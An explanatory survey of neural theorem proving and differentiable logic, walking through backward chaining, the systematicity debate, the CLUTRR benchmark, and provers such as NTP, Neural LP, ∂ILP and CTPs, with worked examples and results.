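# Neural theorem proving and differentiable logic: can systems trained by gradient descent learn to reason logically?

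## What is logical reasoning, and how is learning it tested?

Neural theorem proving uses neural networks to find logical proofs. Differentiable logic, a related field, rewrites logical inference as smooth numerical operations so that a network can learn through them. Both combine two very different styles of computing. A logic program applies exact rules to discrete symbols, and one wrong symbol invalidates the result. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in that chain, called parameters, a little at a time until the outputs are close to the desired ones.

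The phrase "neural theorem proving" refers to two largely separate lines of work. Some researchers turn the search for a proof into a trainable network. Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017) called their version the Neural Theorem Prover (NTP) in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*. Others build language-model provers by training a language model, a network that produces text, to write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, where a program called a proof checker accepts or rejects every step. In either case, a system that gives right answers may have learned the rules of logic, or it may have learned regularities that happen to hold in its training examples.

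### Facts, rules and proofs

Logical deduction means drawing conclusions that must be true if the starting statements are true. Rocktäschel (2017), in *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing*, explains it with the family from the cartoon *The Simpsons*. Four statements are enough to begin:

1. fatherOf(abe, homer)
2. parentOf(homer, lisa)
3. parentOf(homer, bart)
4. grandfatherOf(X, Y) if fatherOf(X, Z) and parentOf(Z, Y)

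Statements 1 to 3 are facts, each stating that a relation holds between particular individuals. Statement 4 is a rule, so its conclusion holds whenever its conditions do. X, Y and Z are variables that can stand for anybody, as long as each letter stands for the same person throughout the rule. The rule therefore also applies to families not yet in the database.

To use a rule, a program has to match statements with one another. Unification does this by comparing two statements position by position and finding values for the variables that make them identical. For example, parentOf(Z, bart) matches parentOf(homer, bart) because the relation names agree, Z takes the value homer, and bart agrees with bart. But parentOf(Z, bart) does not match parentOf(homer, lisa), because bart and lisa are different constants and neither can change.

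Suppose someone wants to know who Bart's grandfather is. The goal is grandfatherOf(Q, bart), with Q unknown. Backward chaining starts from this goal and works back towards the facts:

1. No fact mentions grandfatherOf, but the conclusion of the rule does. Unification sets X to Q and Y to bart.
2. The conditions of the rule now replace the goal. Two subgoals remain: fatherOf(Q, Z) and parentOf(Z, bart).
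3. The subgoal fatherOf(Q, Z) matches fact 1, which sets Q to abe and Z to homer.
4. Because Z is now homer, the other subgoal has become parentOf(homer, bart). Fact 2 fails to match it and fact 3 succeeds. Nothing remains to prove, and the answer is Q = abe.

Step 4 must use the value of Z from step 3. Otherwise, the program might pair Abe with the child of some unrelated parent. The search also branches. A goal needs only one fact or rule to prove it, but a rule succeeds only if all its conditions do. Rocktäschel and Riedel therefore describe the algorithm as two procedures, OR and AND, that call each other until the proof succeeds, fails or reaches a depth limit.

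Forward chaining starts from the known facts instead. It applies the rules to them, adds whatever follows, and repeats until nothing new appears. Here the first round yields grandfatherOf(abe, lisa) and grandfatherOf(abe, bart). If the database also held a rule that every grandfather is a grandparent, a second round would add two grandparent facts, and a third would add nothing. Forward chaining derives Lisa's grandfather even though the goal doesn't require it, while backward chaining pursues only what is relevant to the goal but can reach dead ends.

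Logic programs are reliable because they match symbols exactly, but this also makes them brittle. Rocktäschel gives the example of a user who asks for someone's grandpa when the database records only a grandfather. Unless someone has written a rule connecting the two words, the program finds no answer. People can see that the words mean the same thing, and neural networks can learn this from data, which is the main reason to combine them with logic.

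### Why exact matching blocks learning

Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the network's output lies from the desired output. For each parameter, the training procedure works out the gradient, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly, and then moves the parameter a small distance the opposite way:

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

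For example, a network might multiply its input by a single parameter θ and be trained on one example, with input 2 and target output 6. If θ starts at 1, the network outputs 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 moves θ to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring θ towards 3. In large networks, the backpropagation algorithm computes the gradients for all parameters together, working from the output back to the input. It works only if every operation in the network responds smoothly to small changes.

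Unification gives gradient descent no useful gradient because it tests whether two symbols are exactly equal. Suppose a network stores each symbol as a vector (a list of numbers), with (0.9, 0.2) for grandpaOf and (0.8, 0.3) for grandfatherOf. The test returns 0, for "different", and still returns 0 if 0.9 changes to 0.89. The gradient is therefore zero, and the vectors don't move, however many examples show that the words are interchangeable. Rocktäschel and Riedel avoided this problem by replacing the equality test with a score that rises smoothly as two vectors approach each other.

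### The argument from systematicity

Doubts about whether networks can reason are older than any of these systems. In the 1980s psychologists began to model the mind with neural networks, an approach known as connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, objected that human abilities come in related clusters, a property they called systematicity. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising a huge phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, since each entry stands alone. Real speakers have no such gaps, so their knowledge must consist of parts (John, loves, the girl) and ways of combining them. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thoughts are systematic too, and so must also be built from parts.

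Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity argument bears most directly on theorem proving when it is applied to inference. P follows from both "P and Q and R" and "P and Q", and a mind that applies a rule to the form of a statement will draw both conclusions. In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in view, one unit stands for "P and Q and R" and another for "P and Q", and the two units have no parts in common. Such a network could therefore simplify statements with one, three or five parts and fail on those with two, four or six. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a designer could build a network with all the right units, but argued that a theory of the mind has to explain what mechanism produces systematicity, not just stipulate it.

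*Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma this creates for connectionism. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they are inadequate as a theory of thought. If they explain it by implementing a system of structured symbols, then connectionism only explains how the symbolic system is implemented and is not an alternative to the symbolic theory.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a unit, or a pattern of activity, cannot have parts. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky challenged that assumption. His paper *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* showed how a pattern spread over many units can hold a structure, using a method called the tensor product. In an example from the psychologist Gary Marcus, the vector (1, 1, 0) stands for John and (0, 1, 1) for the role of agent, the one who does the loving. Multiplying every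 number in the first vector by every number in the second gives a three-by-three grid with the rows 011, 011 and 000, which represents "John is the agent".

The same method can encode the whole sentence. If (1, 0, 1) stands for the girl and (1, 0, 0) for the role of the one who is loved, her grid has the rows 100, 000 and 100. Adding it to John's gives 111, 011, 100 for "John loves the girl". Swapping the two people gives 111, 100, 011, a different grid made from the same vectors. The parts can also be recovered, since multiplying the grid for "John loves the girl" by the agent vector gives (2, 2, 0), which is twice John's vector. So a network can store who did what to whom as numbers.

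Defenders of the symbolic theory answered with the other half of the dilemma, that if the network's processes really respond to these parts, it implements a symbol system after all. Smolensky rejected that reading and wanted connectionists to develop new accounts of computation. The dispute matters a good deal for a theory of the mind but less for engineering, where a network that implemented a logical reasoner would be a success. But the tensor product only shows that a suitable representation exists, not whether gradient descent will find one and find operations that treat it uniformly.

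Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, trained a small network to copy four-digit binary numbers, using only numbers that end in 0. Given 1111, the network usually returned 1110. People shown such examples nearly always answer 1111, because they take the rule to be "copy the input". The network fails because backpropagation changes each connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it starts from, so connections from a unit that is always off never change. Each output unit also learns from its own error, so what the network learned about copying the first three digits does not carry over to the fourth.

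Marcus did not conclude that networks cannot follow rules. A network that represents each number as the activity of a single unit can copy any number through one connection of strength 1, so the outcome depends on how the designer encodes the input. A network that applied the same connections to every digit would also succeed, because what it learned from three digits would apply to the fourth. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus later proposed a hybrid approach that combines learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning. In Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, he distinguished how a system arises from how it works, so on this view a network that had learned to manipulate symbols would still count as a hybrid.

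Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that some of the best evidence for symbols in the mind was people's ability to combine ideas, produce novelty and learn quickly. They argue that modern neural networks undermine the inference from those abilities to symbols. If they are right, good performance on a test does not show what mechanism produced it, and what we can conclude from the performance depends on how demanding the test is.

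### Four ways to test what a network learned

In the standard machine learning test, researchers draw problems from one source, train a system on most of them and test it on the rest, called held-out examples. Passing rules out memorisation of individual problems but little else. Marcus's copying network could pass such a test on even numbers it had never seen and still get every odd number wrong.

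A test of systematic generalisation uses new combinations of familiar parts. For example, some training problems might combine "father" with "parent" and others "parent" with "sister", while the test problems combine all three. SCAN, a benchmark in which networks translate short commands into sequences of actions, is one such test.

Length generalisation means solving problems that need more steps than any in training. A network that fails at this may still have learned the rule but lack the capacity to apply it over that many steps. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar point about people, who do better on hard sentences when they have more time, or pencil and paper. They concluded that limited performance is compatible with full knowledge of the rule.

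The remaining test changes the surface statistics of the problems but not their logic, by altering names or wording or adding irrelevant sentences. If most training stories about baseball have the answer "grandfather", a network can score well by looking for baseball, but its score will drop when the stories are rewritten to break that link. Tests of new combinations, longer problems and changed surface statistics are all called out-of-distribution (OOD) because their problems come from a different distribution than the training data.

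### How CLUTRR builds a test

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of short, generated family stories in which a network must name the relation between two characters that the story never states. In one story, Frank goes to the park with his father Brett, then phones his brother Boyd, who takes his son Jim to a baseball game. Brett is also Boyd's father, and Boyd is Jim's father, so Brett is Jim's grandfather. The answer depends on three facts from the story, so the chain has length three.

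The generator first creates a random family with parents, children and marriages. It then fills in every other relation by forward chaining, which means applying the kinship rules repeatedly. Next it picks one relation as the answer and runs backward chaining for a fixed number of rounds, each time replacing a relation with others that imply it, to produce a chain of the desired length. Crowd workers wrote 6,016 paraphrases of chains of one to three facts, which the program combines into longer stories. Names are random, and the networks receive only placeholders for them, so a name offers no clue to the answer.

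Because the generator controls every part of a story, Sinha and colleagues could choose what to leave out of training. They reserved 20% of the paraphrases and 10% of the possible combinations of relations for testing. The reserved combinations all have more than two facts, because a network has to see every two-fact combination to learn the rules. One experiment trained on chains of two and three facts, and another on chains of two, three and four, with 5,000 stories for each length. Both tested on every length from two to ten. Each test used 100 stories per length, so a single run is imprecise (the standard error is five percentage points at 50% accuracy). They repeated everything ten times with fresh stories.

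Another set of stories includes three kinds of unnecessary facts. Some branch off from the chain without rejoining it, some form a longer path between two people already on the chain, and some concern people unconnected to it.

Crowd workers under time pressure correctly answered more than 70% of CLUTRR problems with chains of up to three facts and 40–50% of those with longer chains, while trained annotators with unlimited time solved every example. Every CLUTRR problem reduces to a single path through a family tree, with no negation and no "either, or", so a perfect score would demonstrate command of only a small part of logic.

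The 2019 results show why the design separates language from inference. Sinha and colleagues compared networks that read the stories as text with a graph network that received the facts directly, as a graph of who is related to whom. On clean stories of two and three facts, the graph network scored 100% and the best text network 67%. When training and testing used the same paraphrases, the text networks roughly caught up, which suggests that unfamiliar wording had held them back more than the inference had. Every network, including the graph network, got worse as the chains grew longer, and later work on trainable provers took up the same problem. When the graph network was trained on clean stories and tested on stories with detours, its score fell to 24%, although the added facts did not change the answer. After training on stories with detours, it scored 98%.

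## How can proof search be trained by gradient descent?

Gradient descent can train a prover only if some of its yes-or-no decisions become matters of degree, and the designer has to choose which ones. The Neural Theorem Prover (NTP) lets two symbols match to a degree. Two other systems from 2017, Neural LP and ∂ILP, keep the matching exact and put adjustable weights on the choice of rules.

### Matching symbols by degree

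In an NTP every relation name and every constant has a vector, which starts out random and which training adjusts. Variables have no vectors, and the program records their values just as ordinary backward chaining does. Rocktäschel and Riedel measure how well two symbols match by the distance between their vectors:

similarity = exp(−distance / 2μ²)

They set the constant μ to 1/√2, which makes 2μ² equal to 1, so the score is exp(−distance). Identical vectors score 1, vectors 0.1 apart score 0.905, and vectors 3 apart score 0.05. The earlier example vectors for grandpaOf and grandfatherOf, (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.3), are 0.141 apart and score 0.868. Changing 0.9 to 0.89 raises the score to 0.874, so gradient descent can now use the slope of the score to adjust the vectors.

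The unification step, unify, takes two statements and a proof state, which holds the variable values and score so far. Assigning a value to a variable doesn't change the score. When unify compares two symbols, it computes their similarity. The new score is the smallest of the old score and all these similarities. Unify rejects a pair of statements only if they have different numbers of arguments.

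### Building and scoring a proof

The OR and AND procedures of backward chaining keep their roles but now pass on scores as well as variable values. OR runs unify on a goal and the conclusion of every rule in the database, counting a fact as a rule with no conditions. It then hands each rule's conditions to AND. AND fills in the known variable values in the first condition and calls OR to prove it. For each proof OR returns, AND goes on to the remaining conditions. When no conditions remain, the proof is complete.

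Because nearly every match succeeds to some degree, the recursion needs an external limit. Each call from AND to OR uses one unit of depth, and a branch fails when none is left. Rocktäschel and Riedel set the limit to two in their experiments, which leaves room for one rule whose conditions then match facts directly. They also forbid a proof from using the same rule twice, a crude way to prevent loops. An NTP with this restriction cannot trace ancestors back ten generations by applying a single rule repeatedly, as an exact prover can.

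A proof's score is the lowest similarity anywhere in it, since every match has to hold for the conclusion to follow. Rocktäschel considered multiplying the similarities instead, but expected this to make training unstable for longer proofs, because gradients can become extremely large over many multiplications. Multiplying would also penalise long proofs, since ten matches of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35 but a minimum of 0.9. The goal's score is the highest score of any proof, because one good proof is enough.

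The program does all the branching once, before training, by building a network that contains every proof up to the depth limit for goals of a given form. That network then scores any goal of that form.

### One goal, worked through

Suppose the goal is grandpaOf(abe, bart), which is true. The database holds the grandfather rule and the three facts about the Simpsons. The vectors for grandpaOf and grandfatherOf are 0.1 apart.

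1. OR matches the goal with the rule's conclusion, grandfatherOf(X, Y). X takes the value abe and Y takes bart. The relation names are similar but not identical, so the score is exp(−0.1) = 0.905.
2. AND turns the first condition into fatherOf(abe, Z). This matches fatherOf(abe, homer) perfectly, Z takes the value homer, and the score stays at 0.905.
3. The second condition is now parentOf(homer, bart), which is a fact. The proof is complete with a score of 0.905.

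OR also compares the goal directly with every fact, including parentOf(homer, bart). The constant bart matches exactly, but grandpaOf and parentOf are 0.9 apart (similarity 0.407), and abe and homer are 1.2 apart (similarity 0.301). An exact prover would reject this match, but the NTP keeps it as a proof with a score of 0.301. If all the other proofs also score below 0.905, the maximum is 0.905, which comes from the proof that uses the rule.

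The target score for a true goal is 1, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the actual score, here −log(0.905) = 0.100. Since the score is exp(−distance), the loss on a true goal is the largest distance in its best proof. Only the vectors for grandpaOf and grandfatherOf receive a gradient, because the maximum selects their proof over the direct match and the minimum selects their match over the perfect ones in that proof. One step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 moves each of the two vectors 0.01 towards the other. Their distance falls to 0.08 and the score rises to 0.923.

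If the goal were false, its target would be 0 and the loss would be −log(1 − 0.905) = 2.35. The gradient would then be about 9.5 times as large and would push the same two vectors apart.

Updating only the best-scoring proof causes trouble early in training, when the vectors are random and which proof scores best is largely an accident. If the direct match had scored 0.95, its weakest similarity would have received the whole update and the correct rule would have received none. *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration* (2019) proposes adding up the loss over several proofs, either the k highest-scoring ones or the best one along each broad path, so that a proof with a low score now can still become the best one later. Rocktäschel and Riedel addressed the problem differently, by training the NTP together with ComplEx, a model that scores each fact directly from its three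 vectors without any proof, and having the two share their vectors. Training ComplEx updates all three vectors of a fact at once, which brings similar symbols together sooner. After training, only the NTP is used to answer questions.

### Learning rules nobody wrote down

In the example a person supplied the grandfather rule. An NTP can also learn rules, provided that someone supplies their shape in a rule template such as this one:

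#1(X, Y) if #2(X, Z) and #3(Z, Y)

Each numbered symbol stands for an unknown relation and has its own vector. These vectors start out random, and training adjusts them along with all the other vectors. If known facts become easier to prove as #1 approaches grandfatherOf, #2 approaches fatherOf and #3 approaches parentOf, gradient descent moves them in that direction. The survey *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes this process as soft unification making new relations very similar to existing ones.

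The designer also decides how many copies of each template to include. For three of their four databases, Rocktäschel and Riedel used 20 copies each of three templates, in which one relation implies another, one relation implies another with its arguments swapped, or two relations form a chain. For the hardest task on the fourth database, which covers countries and their regions, they added a template with three conditions, because a country's region can be inferred in that task from a neighbour of its neighbour. The designer can thus build much of the answer into a template.

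To read a learned rule, the program replaces each unknown relation with the nearest known one. The rule's confidence is the lowest similarity among these replacements. If the three vectors end up 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1 from their nearest neighbours, the confidence is exp(−0.2) = 0.819, and no proof that uses the rule can score higher.

Training needs false statements as well as true ones, but databases usually list only true ones. For each known fact, the program therefore replaces the first argument, the second or both with random constants and checks that the result is not in the database. It draws new corrupted facts in every round. With a target y of 1 for known facts and 0 for corrupted ones, the loss on a score s is

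loss = −y log(s) − (1 − y) log(1 − s)

Each training batch held ten known facts and forty corrupted ones. Some of the corrupted facts may be true, since the database is incomplete and the goal is to fill its gaps.

When the program trains on a known fact, that fact would match its own copy in the database with a score of 1, leaving no loss to learn from. The program therefore masks the copy by setting the score of that match to 0, so that it must prove the fact from the rest of the database.

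### Neural LP: rules as matrix products

*Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) replaces the search for matching facts with matrix multiplication. Its system, Neural LP, represents each relation as a matrix with one row and one column for every individual in the database. An entry is 1 if the relation holds between the row's individual and the column's, and 0 otherwise. Neural LP represents each individual as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

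With the order abe, homer, lisa, bart, the list for Bart is (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying the parentOf matrix by this list gives (0, 1, 0, 0), which marks Homer as Bart's parent. Multiplying the fatherOf matrix by that result gives (1, 0, 0, 0), which marks Abe as Homer's father. Together, the two multiplications apply the grandfather rule. If Bart had more recorded parents, the same multiplications would follow every possible Z at once.

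Learning rules by giving every possible rule its own weight quickly becomes impractical, because a database with 25 relations offers 625 chains of two relations and 15,625 chains of three. Yang and colleagues instead give every relation a weight at each step, with the weights at each step adding up to 1, and multiply by the weighted sum of all the matrices. Suppose the first step, from Bart, gives parentOf a weight of 0.8 and fatherOf 0.2, and the second gives fatherOf 0.9 and parentOf 0.1. Homer then gets a score of 0.8 and Abe 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Training raises the score of the correct answer, so the gradient strengthens parentOf in the first step and fatherOf in the second.

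Multiplying the weights across steps recovers the rules. Here "father of a parent" has a confidence of 0.72, "father of a father" 0.18, "parent of a parent" 0.08 and "parent of a father" 0.02. The drawback of this saving, at least in this simple form, is that it can give weight to invalid rules. If a conclusion follows either from A and then B or from C and then D, giving each relation half the weight at its step also gives a quarter of the weight to A followed by D and a quarter to C followed by B, even if neither is valid.

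Rules also differ in length, so Neural LP keeps the result of every step in a memory and starts each new step from a weighted mixture of the earlier results. The final answer is also a weighted mixture, so the system can represent a short rule by giving most of the weight to an early result. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence while carrying information forward, takes the relation in question as input and produces all these weights. Since the system learns nothing about particular individuals, its rules also apply to people added to the database after training.

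### ∂ILP: choosing among rules written out in advance

In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2017) developed ∂ILP, a differentiable version of inductive logic programming (ILP). ILP methods look for rules that, together with given facts, imply every positive example and no negative one. ∂ILP generates all the candidate rules that fit a template, then uses gradient descent to choose among them.

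One of their examples has four individuals, a to d, each linked to the next. If the link is parentOf, the task is to define ancestorOf. One template allows no variables besides X and Y and no relation except parentOf, and it yields 8 candidate rules. Another allows one extra variable and requires a learned relation among the conditions, and it yields 58. The correct solution takes one rule from each list:

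- ancestorOf(X, Y) if parentOf(X, Y)
- ancestorOf(X, Y) if parentOf(X, Z) and ancestorOf(Z, Y)

The recursive rule, which has ancestorOf in its own conditions, lets the definition cover any number of generations. ∂ILP gives a weight to each of the 8 × 58 = 464 possible pairs of rules and converts the weights into probabilities that add up to 1. Evans and Grefenstette first tried one weight per rule, which needs only 66, but that version got stuck on the harder tasks.

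To test the candidates, ∂ILP runs forward chaining on degrees of truth. Every possible fact has a value between 0 and 1, starting at 1 for the given facts and 0 for the rest. To apply a rule such as "r(X, Y) if p(X, Z) and q(Z, Y)", ∂ILP multiplies the values of the two conditions and keeps the highest product over all choices of Z. If p(a, a) is 1.0, q(a, b) is 0, p(a, b) is 0.9 and q(b, b) is 0.8, then Z = a gives 0 and Z = b gives 0.72, so r(a, b) gets 0.72. For every pair of rules, ∂ILP keeps the higher of the two results. It then averages these results over all pairs, weighted by the pairs' probabilities, and merges the average y with the fact's old value x as x + y − xy. It repeats this process for a fixed number of steps.

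Suppose training has narrowed the ancestor problem down to two pairs. The correct pair has a probability of 0.6. The other, with 0.4, contains a useless rule in place of the recursive one. After three steps, the values are as follows:

- ancestorOf(a, b) has a value of 1, because both pairs derive it.
- ancestorOf(a, c) has 0.84. Only the correct pair derives it, which gives 0.6 in step two, and step three raises this to 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36.
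- ancestorOf(a, d) has 0.36. It depends on ancestorOf(b, d), which itself stands at 0.6, and the correct pair again counts for only 0.6.

All three statements are true, so their values should be 1. The loss on the last is −log(0.36) = 1.02, and gradient descent on this loss raises the weight of the correct pair. Doubt about a rule compounds when a deduction uses it repeatedly, so long chains keep their full value only when the probability is close to 1.

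### What each design can express, and at what cost

All three systems have the handling of variables built in, so they don't have to learn it. When Z appears in two conditions, the program ensures that it stands for the same person in both. Gradient descent determines which rules to trust and, in the NTP, which names mean the same thing. The systems differ in which rules they allow and in how much a person must decide beforehand.

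| | NTP | Neural LP | ∂ILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of inference | Backward from the goal | Step by step from the individual in the question | Forward from the facts |
| What training adjusts | Vectors for symbols and for unknown relations in rules | Weights on relations at each step | Weights on pairs of candidate rules |
| Treats similar names as alike | Yes | No | No |
| Rules it can express | Any shape in the templates, each rule once per proof | Chains of two-place relations | Two-condition rules, including recursive ones and ones with invented relations |
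| What a person supplies | Shape and number of rules, depth limit | Maximum rule length | Invented relations, number of extra variables per rule, number of steps |
| Main cost | Number of possible proofs | Matrix products for many relations at every step | Memory |

∂ILP has the richest language of the three. It can invent a helper relation, such as "two more than", and use it to define the even numbers. However, relations can have at most two arguments, rules cannot mention constants, and each learned relation has exactly two rules with two conditions each. The last restriction matters little, because helper relations can split up a longer definition. Evans and Grefenstette see the ban on constants as an advantage, because a system that can only write rules with variables cannot memorise individual cases and so "is doomed to generalise". ∂ILP's rules are general in form, but training may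 not find the right ones, and on harder problems success often depends on the random starting weights.

An NTP template fixes where every variable in a rule goes. A ∂ILP template states only how many extra variables a rule may have and whether it may use learned relations, so it reveals less about the rule to be learned. Evans and Grefenstette nevertheless call the need for templates the key weakness of ILP systems, including their own. They tried generating templates automatically, starting with the simplest, and running them in batches on a large cluster of machines, which replaced human judgement with a huge amount of computing. *Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* (Gao, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) does away with templates, but its system still assumes that rules form chains and enforces this with extra terms in the loss. One term penalises a rule if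 a variable that is missing from the conclusion appears only once in the conditions, because that variable would not link any conditions.

The main drawback of the NTP's flexibility is the number of proofs it must score. An exact prover abandons a branch as soon as two symbols differ, but soft matching almost never fails. Suppose a database has 1,000 facts and a rule has two conditions. The first condition matches all 1,000 facts to some degree, and each match supplies a value for Z. For each of these values, the second condition again matches all 1,000 facts. This one rule therefore produces 1,000,000 proof scores, of which the NTP keeps only the highest. A third condition would raise the number to a billion. The program cannot skip the poor proofs without some other way to identify them.

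Rocktäschel and Riedel compute many of these matches in parallel on graphics processors. They also propose a shortcut called K max, in which the program keeps only the K best matches after the first condition and continues with those. Setting K to 10 reduces the million scores to 10,000, but the gradient is no longer exact, because the best proof may begin with a match outside the top ten.

*NLProlog* (2019) separates searching from learning. Its prover first finds the best proof under the current similarities. Because a proof's score can only fall as the proof grows, a search can drop any partial proof that already scores below the best complete one. Training then computes gradients only for the best proof's score, since the final score depends on that proof alone. The system answers questions posed in ordinary language. Training raises the score of the right answer and lowers that of the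 highest-scoring wrong one.

∂ILP is limited instead by memory. It stores a value for every possible fact under every pair of rules, and the memory it needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of individuals. By Evans and Grefenstette's formula, the ancestor problem requires storing up to about 276,000 numbers with four individuals and about 2.8 billion with a hundred, or 11 gigabytes at four bytes each. Neural LP handles large databases best, and Rocktäschel and Riedel acknowledged that it scales better than the NTP. Yang and colleagues ran it on a database of 40,943 entries from the dictionary WordNet, though with rules of at most two steps. On a database with 1,345 relations, they limited each question to 128 of them.

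### Generating rules for each goal

K max reduces the number of facts that an NTP considers, but OR still tries every rule on every goal, even irrelevant rules. With 60 rules, a single line of subgoals three levels deep has 60 × 60 × 60 = 216,000 possible sequences of rules. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Minervini, Riedel and colleagues, 2020) introduces the Conditional Theorem Prover (CTP), which replaces the stored list of rules with a small network called select. This network takes the goal as input and produces a few rules for it. With three rules per goal, the 216,000 sequences become 27.

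In its simplest version, select multiplies the vector of the goal's relation by three matrices and adds a constant vector to each result. One result serves as the relation in the conclusion and the other two as the relations in the conditions. The variables have fixed places, as in an NTP template:

#1(X, Y) if #2(X, Z) and #3(Z, Y)

For the goal grandfatherOf(abe, bart), well-trained matrices would turn the vector for grandfatherOf into vectors close to those for grandfatherOf, fatherOf and parentOf. The rest of the proof works as in an NTP. Every operation in select is smooth, so the gradient passes from the proof's score into the matrices. The system uses the success or failure of its proofs to learn which rules to propose.

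Minervini and colleagues also describe two variants. In one, select can only produce weighted averages of the vectors of known relations. This assumes that rules consist of relations already in the database, and it needs fewer parameters when there are few relations. With 20 relations and vectors of 100 numbers, each matrix has 2,000 entries instead of 10,000. The other variant makes the learned rules easier to inspect. Anyone can read an NTP's rules one by one, but the simplest CTP contains them only implicitly, in its matrices. The memory-based variant therefore stores a fixed number of rules as vectors and uses the goal to decide how much weight each one gets. The stored rules are readable, but if two rules share the weight for a goal, the result is a blend that may match neither.

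A CTP still needs a person to fix the shape of its rules, and it still has to compare the last subgoals with the facts. In separate work on Greedy NTPs, Minervini and colleagues reduced that computation too, by considering only the k best-matching facts and rules for each goal. A CTP does not, however, need a larger rule list to build a longer proof. OR calls select rules afresh for every subgoal, using the same matrices at every depth, so what the matrices have learned about grandfatherOf applies at the tenth subgoal as well as at the first.

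## Do trainable provers learn rules that hold on longer problems?

The rule "a father's parent is a grandparent" holds in families of any size, so a prover that learns it from short proofs should be able to use it in long ones. The trainable provers can express such rules, but only experiments can show whether gradient descent finds them. The first experiments tested this indirectly, by having provers predict facts missing from a database.

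### Filling gaps in a map of the world

In 2017 the NTP's designers tried it on Countries, a database of 244 countries, 23 subregions such as Western Europe and 5 regions such as Europe. Its 1,158 facts record which countries are neighbours and where each country and subregion lies. The prover has to find the region of 20 test countries, and three versions of the task remove more and more of the evidence:

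- S1 leaves out each test country's region but keeps its subregion. One rule is enough: X lies in Y if X lies in Z and Z lies in Y.
- S2 also leaves out the subregion, so the prover has to look at a neighbour: X lies in Y if X borders Z and Z lies in Y. This rule is sometimes wrong, because neighbours can lie in different regions.
- S3 also leaves out the region of any training country that borders a test country. The prover can still go through a neighbour's neighbour, which takes a rule with three conditions.

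The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 100 when every true statement ranks above every false one, and about 20 for a random ranking, because one candidate region in five is right. Trained on its own, the NTP averaged 90.8 ± 15.4 on S1, 87.4 ± 11.7 on S2 and 56.7 ± 17.6 on S3, where the ± figures show how much its results varied between runs. ComplEx, which scores each fact from its vectors without any proof, averaged 99.4, 88.0 and 48.4 and never varied by more than ±6.3. The NTP beat ComplEx only on S3, by 8.3 points, which is less than half the variation in its own results there.

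These results show why the NTP needed an auxiliary loss for link prediction, which means guessing which facts are missing from a database. A system that trained the NTP and ComplEx together on shared vectors beat ComplEx alone on all three tasks by a statistically significant margin. It also learned the rules that the tasks call for, with confidences of 0.90 for the S1 rule, 0.63 for the S2 rule and 0.32 for the S3 rule. A proof can't score higher than the confidence of its rule, so no proof using the S3 rule could score above 0.32.

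The auxiliary loss mattered even more on Kinship, a database of family terms from the Alyawarra people of Central Australia. Systems were scored by mean reciprocal rank, in which a true fact counts as 1 if it ranks first among its corrupted versions, ½ if it ranks second, and so on, and these values are averaged. The NTP alone scored 0.60, the combined system 0.80 and ComplEx 0.81, so adding the prover to the vectors did not improve the score.

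In *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale*, Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues (2018) compared each goal only with its nearest fact, found by a fast approximate search. This raised the S3 score to 85.6 and cut its spread to ±7.1, but on UMLS, a medical database, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.88 to 0.76. The method also allowed training on 112,581 facts from the dictionary WordNet. The rules learned there included a sensible one, that X has the instance Y if Y is a type of X, with a confidence of 0.995, and a false one, that X has the part Y if Y is similar to X, with a confidence of 0.998. A false rule can score as high as a true one because confidence measures how close a rule's vectors are to those of known relations.

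Later provers did better on the same databases. In 2020, Minervini and colleagues reported that CTPs, which generate a few rules for each goal, scored 94.8 on the Countries task S3, against 92.2 for Neural LP. On Kinship, the mean reciprocal ranks were 0.764 for CTPs and 0.619 for Neural LP. But high scores on Countries are weak evidence about longer problems, because no question there needs a rule with more than three conditions, and the NTP's designers had supplied a template of that length.

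### Planting a rule and looking for it

Real databases are also limited as tests because nobody knows their true rules, so researchers can check only the predictions. De Jong and Sha avoided this problem in *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration* by generating artificial databases and planting a rule in each one. A typical database had 400 individuals and five properties, and each individual had each property with probability one half, except where the planted rule required otherwise. For example, under one rule everyone with properties A and B also had C.

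The NTP received three blank rules of the correct shape. After training, de Jong and Sha checked whether any of the three matched the planted rule, and repeated this 50 times. They also tested the NTP's predictions on facts that the planted rule implies but that they had kept out of training. They measured these predictions by ROC-AUC, the chance that a true fact scores higher than a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

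| Planted rule | Runs in which the NTP recovered it | ROC-AUC of its predictions | Recovery after changing the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 48% | 0.91 | 100% |
| Two conditions | 4% | 0.81 | 92% |
| Two conditions, with relations between pairs | 2% | 0.89 | 92% |
| Three conditions | 2% | 0.81 | 64% |

When the rule had two conditions, the NTP almost never found it, though its predictions were far better than guessing. Recovery stayed at 2% even when the data covered 800 individuals, and using 50 blank rules raised it only to 6%.

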